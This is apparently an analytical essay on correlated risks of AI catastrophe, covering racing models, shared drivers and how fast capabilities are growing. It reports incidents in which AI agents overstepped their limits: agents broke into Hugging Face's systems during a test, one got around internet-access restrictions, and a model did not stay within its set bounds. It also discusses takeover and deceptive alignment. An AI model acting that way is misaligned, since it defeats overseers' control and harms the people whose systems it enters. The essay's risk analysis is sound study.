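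If every pair of routes is positively correlated, the chance of at least one catastrophe must be below the independent figure when there are two routes, but not when there are four. Bernard and colleagues, who study correlated risks of death, point out that correlations between pairs don't fully describe how more than two risks are related. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all four routes end in catastrophe together, and otherwise each has a 9% chance of doing so alone. Each route then has a 10% probability, and any two coincide 1% of the time, so every pair is uncorrelated. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1% plus four times 9%, or 37%, which is above the independent figure. With the 0.21 correlation of the moderate version, the total for four routes could be as low as 22.5%, if no more than two catastrophes ever came together, or as high as 31.2%, if they came either alone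 or all at once, so a forecaster who knows only the pairwise correlation still has almost nine points of uncertainty.

### Shared causes within a single route

The argument above holds the probability of each route fixed. News that companies are racing harder than anyone thought would raise all four probabilities, and with them the chance of at least one catastrophe. The association inequality shows only that assuming independence will not understate that chance if each route's probability is correct, so it gives no reason to welcome shared causes.

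Estimating that probability may also involve correlations, because a single route often requires several safeguards to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each of which has a 10% chance of failing and would prevent a disaster on its own if it worked. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai also compare seven real alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many could fail under the same conditions.

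Correlation lowers the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong, but raises the chance that they all do. Suppose a route leads to catastrophe only if two safeguards both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 1%. If they depend on a shared driver as strongly as the routes do in the moderate version, the chance is 2.9%, and in the strong version it is 6.8%. Someone who had assumed independence would need to raise their estimate for the route before adjusting for its overlap with other routes. If the same mistake affected all four routes, correcting it could easily raise the total chance of catastrophe by more than the overlap lowered it.

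### Small risks and dominant routes

Correlation can matter even when each risk is small. Four routes at 1% each have a total risk of anywhere from 1% to 4%, depending on how the routes are related, and in relative terms that range is as wide as it is for routes at 10%. People sometimes assume that correlation matters only for large risks, because small ones so rarely coincide. Small risks do rarely coincide when they are independent, and the total for these four routes would then be 3.94%, close to the 4% found by adding them up.

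Small risks can overlap if they are all concentrated in the same few unlucky worlds. Suppose the driver has a 2.5% chance of being bad, and each route has a 34% chance if it is, as in the moderate version, but only a 0.15% chance otherwise. Each route then has a probability of about 1%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 2.6%, compared with 3.9% if the routes were independent. That is a reduction of a third, compared with about a quarter in the moderate version. Small risks are also the ones most likely to be small because something unusual has to go wrong first.

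Correlation matters less when one route is much more likely than the rest. Suppose misalignment has a probability of 20% and the other three routes have 5%, 3% and 2%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then between 20% and 30% however the routes are correlated, and 27.8% if they are independent. Assuming independence could overstate the risk by a factor of 1.4 at most, compared with 3.4 for four routes at 10% each. If someone already puts the probability of an AI takeover at 90%, the other routes can add at most 10 percentage points, so correlation has little effect on their total.

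### More than one catastrophe

Correlation can lower the chance of at least one catastrophe without lowering the average number of catastrophes. With four routes at 10% each, the expected number is 0.4 whether or not they are correlated, because it is the sum of the route probabilities. If more histories have no catastrophe, the others must have more catastrophes on average. The table shows how the three versions divide up the possibilities.

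| Number of catastrophes | Independent | Moderate driver | Strong driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 73.9% | 83.0% |
| Exactly one | 29.2% | 15.4% | 7.0% |
| Two or more | 5.2% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| All four (included in the row above) | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The moderate driver doubles the chance of two or more catastrophes. The strong driver makes two or more slightly less likely than the moderate one does, but makes all four far more likely. When at least one catastrophe occurs, the average number is 1.2 if the routes are independent, 1.5 with the moderate driver and 2.4 with the strong one.

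This assumes that one catastrophe does not prevent another. Extinction would, and survivors of a lesser disaster might shut down AI development. If the first catastrophe always prevented the others, there would never be more than one, but the chance of at least one would stay the same because the first would still happen.

Whether correlation is good or bad therefore depends on what one is worried about. Bernard and colleagues prove that for two risks of death with fixed probabilities, more correlation always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, meaning worse for anyone who thinks that each additional death matters more than the one before. The same reasoning applies to two routes. A country that had lost 100 million people in a pandemic might recover, but it would have much more trouble if a war followed, so a person concerned with recoverable disasters has reason to fear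 correlation. For someone who cares only about extinction, it would be better to have the dangers concentrated in the same few possible worlds, because a second catastrophe can't make extinction any worse.

### Closing a route or improving the driver

Correlation also affects how much it helps to make a single route safe. When risks are independent, the chances of surviving them multiply, so the benefit of reducing one depends on how large the others are. Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% helps more than raising the second from 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% (3.6%) is more than 4% of 80% (3.2%). In their experiment, people dividing a fixed budget among several such risks spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks they were least likely to survive.

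A commenter on Elga's post objected that when every risk is 10% or less, the total benefit is close to the sum of the separate reductions, and Elga agreed that the effect is modest for risks of that size, but this assumes the risks are independent. Eliminating one of four 10% routes lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by 7.3 percentage points if the routes are independent, 3.9 with the moderate driver, 1.7 with the strong one, and not at all if the four always coincide. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential step can make one pathway safer, but that any claim about overall risk has to account for alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

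Fixing the driver reduces the risk much more. In the moderate version, if the driver were certain to be good, each route would have a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the chance of at least one would fall from 26.1% to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. Eliminating three of the four routes would still leave a 10% chance.

This comparison leaves out how hard each change would be. Securing a few laboratories may be far easier than stopping several governments from racing. But even a partial improvement in the driver would help. Each percentage point off the chance that the driver is bad lowers the total by about 0.73 points, so cutting that chance from 25% to 20% would lower the total by 3.7 points, almost as much as eliminating one of the four routes.

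## Racing between companies and between states

The driver in these calculations was abstract, and the real condition writers most often substitute for it is racing. Racing means choosing one's pace in order to be first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the word to anyone whose decisions about advanced AI are based mainly on the goal of reaching AGI before others. Progress can be fast without racing. A drug company with no competitors still wants to sell its new medicine soon, because patients are waiting and money earned now is worth more than money earned later. If it hears that another company is testing the same medicine and responds by cutting its own trials from three years to one, the two-year cut is due to racing.

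Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large this effect could be for AI. In the model, three labs take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when the labs compete, but would take 69 months under a common rule that set the best pace for the three as a group. The labs are equally selfish and impatient in both cases, so the whole difference comes from their acting separately. The chance of catastrophe from misalignment is 75% at the racing pace and about 4% at the slower one. This factor of 18 is close to the factor of 17 in the moderate version of the two-state model.

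But Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs choose that speed. His result shows how much a hard race could matter for one route, but it is not evidence that the labs are in such a race.

Fast progress is dangerous whatever its cause, but an agreement between rivals would remove only the speed that comes from rivalry. Such an agreement is easier to imagine between companies than between states, because a government can impose one rule on every company in its territory, while nobody can impose one on the United States and China. The two races are also connected. OpenAI, for example, has opposed stricter copyright rules for AI, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

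### Why rivals race when both would rather not

People who favour racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set this out for two actors, such as the United States and China, using numerical payoffs where only the order matters. They then argue for two changes to the payoffs.

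| Outcome for one country | Case for racing | Higher risks | Smaller prize as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The first change lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Both countries still race, since 1 is better than 0, but they end up worse off.

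The second change makes it less valuable for a country to race alone. A country that gets ahead might not stay there, because its rival could steal its best model, train a copy on the model's answers, or sabotage the data centre. The leading country might also lose control of its own systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true in the strict sense, because a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether or not it races. But if the rival races, racing still yields 1 instead of 0, so a country that is unsure what its rival will do can't do worse by racing than by holding back. Their case depends on each country influencing the other, which the table leaves out. If one holds back, the other has less reason to race, and treaties with inspections and sanctions could reduce the temptation further. They take no position on what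 a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

They also mention in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than an adversary's victory. If so, the payoff when both countries race should be below 0 instead of 1, and a country would do better to let its adversary win than to join the race. Much of the disagreement about racing depends on this comparison. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in an AI takeover will want to hold back even if China doesn't, while someone who thinks Chinese domination is the worst possible outcome will want to race.

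According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a very large danger may fail to deter the racers because a catastrophe would hit everyone, whoever caused it. Suppose an untested system has a 30% chance of killing everybody, and a government believes that its rival will switch one on next month regardless. Waiting would not make the government's citizens any safer, so the 30% risk does not affect its decision, and only the fear of coming second does. The risk would matter again if waiting gave both sides time to make the system safer or persuaded the rival to wait too.

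### How much safety a race costs

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut their precautions. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

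In the simplest version, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. On the other hand, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

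s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. Reducing enmity lowers the risk a great deal. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk with five teams drops to 60%.

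The model's most surprising result is that information about capability can raise the risk of disaster. For two bitter rivals with μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither knows how capable anyone is, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team cuts precautions to compensate when it learns that it is weak, and also cuts them when it learns that a rival is close behind. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, sharing information can be safer than having each team know only its own capability. Adding teams can also make a race safer if each knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take chances and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

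In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The higher their parameter m, which they call decisiveness, the less luck matters. If a state gains a lead of 0.1 over an equal rival by skimping on safety, it wins 52.5% of the time when m is 1 and 88% when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by more. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes the race more dangerous than if each side knew only its own, but only when m is high. Otherwise public knowledge tends to reduce the danger, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

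It is unclear how decisive a race for AGI would be. It would be very decisive if self-improving AI systems soon turned a small lead into an overwhelming one, but much less so if rivals could easily steal or copy the leader's model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that the danger grows if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because neither side then gets the full benefit of its own care. This seems closer to AI, where several companies release powerful systems every year. The historical cases in their paper include the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The cases can't confirm the model, because they were chosen to illustrate it,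 but the missile race does show that a state can race hard to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead.

### From a race to each of the four routes

All these models treat the disaster as a single event. The evidence that racing makes each of the four routes more likely is uneven.

The case that racing raises risk is strongest for misalignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because finding that a system is dangerous helps only if the company can stop. Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI down would slow safety research too, because researchers need advanced systems to study and will soon need them as assistants. But a pause would still leave researchers with the best systems built so far and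 more time to work on them.

Some direct evidence also suggests that companies give up safety for speed. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligent systems, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several prominent safety researchers left leading labs that year, saying release dates were taking priority over safety. This evidence does not show how much extra risk resulted.

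*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists three failures that a race makes more likely: developers don't coordinate, don't realise that a system is too powerful to stop, or don't realise that it is misaligned. All three belong to the misalignment route, so they don't link misalignment to the other routes.

Misuse becomes more likely if companies in a hurry neglect security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would raise them to four or five within a few months. A company that paused to improve its security would fall behind its competitors, and a government that was losing a race would have more reason to steal. There is good evidence that companies are vulnerable, but it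 is less clear how much of this is due to racing, because the top level would be hard to reach in any case.

A race between states might reduce misuse in one respect. Many developers now let anyone download their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this as a sign that no real race is under way, because a country determined to win would keep its best models secret. That secrecy would also keep the models from terrorists.

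Racing could plausibly lead to conflict, though the historical record is mixed. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but they have no comparable way to measure AI capability, and tests of it are often misleading. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore both expect to win a war. They also think a race would speed up the automation of warfare. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of nuclear weapons. However, the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and a weaker power that was losing ground might want something similar.

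Emery-Xu and colleagues report that early studies found a correlation between arms races and war, while later studies found it only for some kinds of race. One later study found no increase in conflict when the race involved nuclear weapons or bitter rivals, and at least the first condition would apply to the United States and China. The claim that a race for AGI would provoke a preventive war is still conjecture.

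Erosion is the route least connected to racing. A race gives parliaments and courts less time to adapt, and it encourages secrecy. But a supermarket that lets AI run its purchasing does so to keep up with other supermarkets, and would continue even if every AI developer agreed to slow down. Racing contributes to erosion mainly by making more capable systems available sooner. The connection is closer in the military, because the rivalry that makes a state build powerful AI also gives it a reason to let the AI make decisions.

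### How hard companies and states are racing

The race between states may not have properly begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and that researchers still moved freely between countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that they still don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence. American politicians increasingly talk as if it were. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump has announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the United States races because it believes China is already racing, China may well start racing too.

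There is more evidence of racing between companies. In late 2025, the experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the severity of competition between AI developers or states at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6%, although the survey counted harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is far below 100 million deaths. They thought the chance would fall to about 7% if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. Their estimates for the other two risks fell less steeply, from about 21% to 12%. The survey didn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

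The experts' written comments are more relevant to whether racing is a shared driver. They named race pressure and first-mover advantage as conditions that contribute to the most severe risks on the list, as one would expect if racing makes several routes to catastrophe more likely. The respondents had volunteered to rate dangers in their own specialities, so they may be more worried than most of their colleagues.

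In February 2026, competition limited a safety policy at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version of the policy dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team behaves in much the same way in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when everyone's capabilities are known. Its level of safety equals its lead divided by e, so a team with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic kept many other precautions, and dropping a promise to pause is different from carrying on when a pause is needed, but the new condition makes its caution depend on how close its rivals are.

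OpenAI's behaviour later that year is evidence to the contrary. In July, during a test of hacking skills, a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned training run until the end of August. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused training again, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

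A company that cared only about being first would have done none of this. But the pauses followed visible, embarrassing failures, and the first lasted two weeks, while the gap between racing and coordination in Gan's model is more than four years. The pauses show that a company will slow down when something has obviously gone wrong, though a danger that gave no warning would not have the same effect.

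Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This is the only one of the three proposals that a company can carry out alone without falling behind.

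Gan finds that when one lab slows down by itself, it achieves much less than a rule that applies to all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly. He therefore expects little change in pace from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, which may well reduce the risk, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

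Within eight months, companies had both weakened their commitments and stopped work they had planned. A forecaster has good reason to be unsure how hard they will race in the next few years, so the routes to catastrophe remain correlated in her forecast.

### Does competition reward safety?

Competition often makes products safer. Carmakers advertise their crash-test results, and parents pay more for a sturdier child seat. AI companies have a similar incentive, since no business wants an agent that deletes its files or leaks its customers' data. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have made commercial sense, because a system that goes beyond its instructions is a bad product. If this incentive were strong enough, more competition would reduce risk, and most writers would be wrong to treat racing as a driver of it.

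The usual reply is that competition rewards only the safety that customers or developers need for themselves. When Ford sold seat belts as an optional extra in the 1950s, few buyers paid for them, so rivals had little competitive reason to fit them. With AI, the people at risk are often strangers to both the company and the customer. Someone who uses a chatbot for a tax return doesn't noticeably benefit from the safeguards that stop another user from designing a virus. As *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out, a developer that restricts dangerous capabilities or protects its models from theft pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to society.

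This reply may even understate the danger of competition. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut their precautions even though a disaster would ruin the winner along with everyone else. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but he and some of his colleagues were still worried when the first test went ahead, even though they would have died with everyone else. Fear that Germany might get the bomb first had helped to speed up the project.

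How much competition helps also varies between the routes. It helps most against misalignment, because customers notice when a system disobeys them, though they would miss one that behaved well only until it was strong enough to take over. It helps less against misuse, because the victims are mostly not customers, unless the law makes companies pay for the harm. Armies want weapons that obey orders, which prevents some accidents, but they also want weapons that react faster than the enemy's. In the case of erosion, the danger comes from what customers are asking for, and the company whose system can take over the most work gets the sale.

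## Rapid growth in AI capability

A race makes AI improve faster, but AI can also improve fast without one, for example if researchers find a better way to train it. Speed may therefore be a shared driver in its own right. People use the word "speed" for three different things, which are how fast capability grows, whether it grows steadily or in sudden jumps, and how much time is left before it reaches a dangerous level.

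Measuring how fast AI capability is growing can't by itself show how much time is left before it becomes dangerous, because nobody knows what level of capability that would take. In the same way, a river rising 2 cm an hour will flood a village in 5 hours if the water is already 10 cm from the top of the bank, but a river rising ten times as fast will take 40 hours if the bank is 8 metres above the water.

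### Keeping capability within a safe range

Joseph Carlsmith sets out a simple model of the problem in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Each AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or released, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or release safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the safety range.

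Safety research extends the range of capabilities a developer can handle safely, risk evaluation measures how close the developer is to the edge of that range, and "capability restraint", Carlsmith's term, is the ability to stop before crossing it. He compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave where touching the slime on the walls releases poison gas. Safety research is a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

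As an invented example, suppose a developer's best system is at level 40, the safe limit is 50, and safety research raises the limit by 5 levels a year. If capability rises by 10 levels a year, it reaches the limit after two years, at level 60. If capability rises by 20 levels a year, it reaches the limit after eight months, at about level 53. But if safety research also went twice as fast, capability would reach the limit after one year, again at level 60. The developer would reach the limit sooner than at the slower pace, but with the same system and the same safety knowledge. So in this model, faster capability growth is more dangerous only to the extent that safety research fails to keep up.

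Carlsmith stresses that the model leaves out a lot. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of degree, and each developer has its own frontier and range, so a careful company can't protect the world from a careless one. People also disagree about where the limit lies, and someone who thinks AI is safe by default would put it so high that the speed of progress hardly matters.

Carlsmith applies the model to losing control of AI but notes that it extends to other dangers that grow with capability. Each route could then have its own limit. Suppose the world can handle AI up to level 45 without a biological disaster, up to 50 without a takeover and up to 55 without a war. If capability climbs slowly, trouble at 45 serves as a warning before capability reaches 50. If it jumps from 40 to 60, it passes all three limits at once, so the disasters can happen together even though their limits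 are well apart.

### Half the time with each generation

Safety research would probably not keep up with faster AI progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to halve the time available for study, and any other doubling of the pace would do the same. If 100 researchers have 12 months with each generation of models, they put in 100 years of work before the next one arrives, compared with 50 if they have six months. Because this happens with every generation, researchers would have done half as much safety work by the time AI reached any given level.

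The usual reply is that better models will make better research assistants, and Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* that people should try extremely hard to use them that way. But at the slower pace, researchers would have twice as long to work with the same assistants.

A better reply is that faster progress may come with more labour. If progress doubled because companies had built twice as many data centres, they could run twice as many AI assistants at each level of capability, and might do the same amount of safety work in half the time. That would depend on how much of the labour went to safety, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to push most of it into making the next model more capable. Some safety work also needs time more than labour. For example, twice as many testers still couldn't observe in six months how a system behaves after a year of use.

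### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of three and a half minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

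These figures are less precise than they look. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12 hours. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's previous set of tasks and 89 days on its current set, but growth has sped up on both.

Since May 2026, METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR fits a curve to a model's results to find its horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. If a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, its horizon depends on a guess about how it would do on tasks it hasn't been given. METR is working on longer tasks. It also warns that its tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs and involve no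 colleagues, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's work.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses a similar method for hacking, but measures the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so this test has nearly reached its limit too. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement is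 less convincing than it would be if Lyptus had not used METR's method.

The newest result, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is from a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test records only success or failure, so a small improvement in ability can look like a sudden jump. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today.

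*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives another sign of a jump in the length of problems models can solve without writing out their reasoning. It estimates that Astra can do this for problems that take a human about 30 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

### Forecasts of much faster or slower growth

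Some researchers expect progress to become far faster than this. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares the growth of human research effort, which is less than 5% a year, with growth in the amount of research AI could do, which is about 25-fold a year. Each year, AI needs roughly a tenth as much computing power to do the same work, and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. If AI did as much research as all human scientists together, it would be doing 25 times as much a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than ten years. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

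This argument relies on trends that may not last. Forethought itself expects training runs to hit limits on electricity and other resources within about a decade. It projects that the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms, will grow about fivefold a year over that period, compared with more than tenfold now. The leading country or company may also find it hard to get far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that each further improvement takes more resources than the last, which makes catching up easier than leading.

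A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, also predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It argues that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small share of their spending on computing power, but that once it makes up a large share, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

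Progress in AI's hacking ability showed no visible slowdown by December 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying there is no evidence that the acceleration will slow. This is good evidence about one skill over eight months, but it doesn't settle whether AI will soon automate science. The pace of progress over the next decade is therefore uncertain. If faster progress makes several routes to catastrophe more dangerous, uncertainty about the pace links those routes in a forecast, just as uncertainty about racing does.

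### What speed does to each route

Forethought imagines the century from 1925 squeezed into ten years. In that scenario, the Second World War takes about seven months, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

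If everything sped up equally, the same things would happen sooner, as in the example where safety research kept pace with capability. But people can't think or learn ten times as fast. Forethought compares this to a century of technology arriving at the usual rate while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Rapid growth in AI capability would also make many dangers arrive together. Governments might have to deal with new bioweapons, insect-sized attack drones and a possible AI takeover within the same few years. They would have no more ministers than before, and a cabinet that spent all its time on one emergency would neglect the others. The routes to catastrophe would therefore become more closely connected, even if the dangers had nothing else in common.

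For misalignment, the main problem with rapid growth is that alignment methods go untested at new levels of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers expect most current alignment techniques to work only up to a certain level of capability. Human reviewers, for example, can train a model out of bad behaviour only if they recognise it. If progress is gradual, developers have a chance to notice when a method starts to fail and replace it. After a sudden jump, the first clear failure might come from a system that can already resist correction.

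Testers are already struggling to replace tests as fast as models solve them. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and according to The Jakarta Post, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said nobody had originally expected a model to pass until the following year.

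Misuse becomes more likely if attackers gain new abilities before defenders have adapted. A company can control who uses its newest model for hacking, but this achieves much less once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI found that recent downloadable models match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may have shrunk only because closed models are improving faster, so the same difference in skill takes fewer months to make up. Either way, defenders have less time to prepare. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. A bank might manage that, but a hospital with old equipment probably can't. Making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software, so the problem could be worse for pathogens, though AISI's figures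 cover only hacking.

Rapid growth can also make conflict more likely, because it widens the capability gap between rivals even if the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose China's best systems are always six months behind America's. If capability doubles every year, the American systems are 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every three months, they are four times as capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough to dominate a rival. A country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and fast growth makes a gap of that size more likely. Fast growth also gives the weaker side less time to find out what the other intends. Forethought gives the example of a nuclear power that is about to perfect its missile defences. Other nuclear powers might feel they had to strike before the defences were finished, because afterwards they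 could no longer retaliate.

Rapid growth in AI capability probably increases the risk of erosion, though a sudden jump could reduce it. Laws and customs already lag behind digital technology, and people who can't follow what is happening have more reason to leave decisions to AI. But Forethought points out that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is under way. A dramatic jump might lead voters to demand limits they would not have thought of during twenty years of small steps.

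### When speed makes the world safer

Forethought does not argue that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate. Rapid progress would bring useful tools sooner, including some that protect against the four routes. According to AISI, defenders report that recent models have made them much better at finding flaws in their own software. Forethought hopes for better systems to detect new pathogens, AI brokers that help rivals reach agreements, and ways to verify that both sides are keeping to a treaty. It also cites evidence that societies spend more on safety as they become richer.

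A new defensive tool protects people only once someone has installed it. If an AI system finds a flaw in the software that hospitals use, an attacker can exploit it the same day in any hospital that hasn't fixed it, while defenders have to fix it in every hospital. Speed is most likely to help where defenders can act as quickly as attackers, as a company can when it updates its own servers. It helps less where protection depends on building work. Forethought suggests fitting indoor spaces with ultraviolet lamps to protect against bioweapons, but someone would have to install them in millions of buildings.

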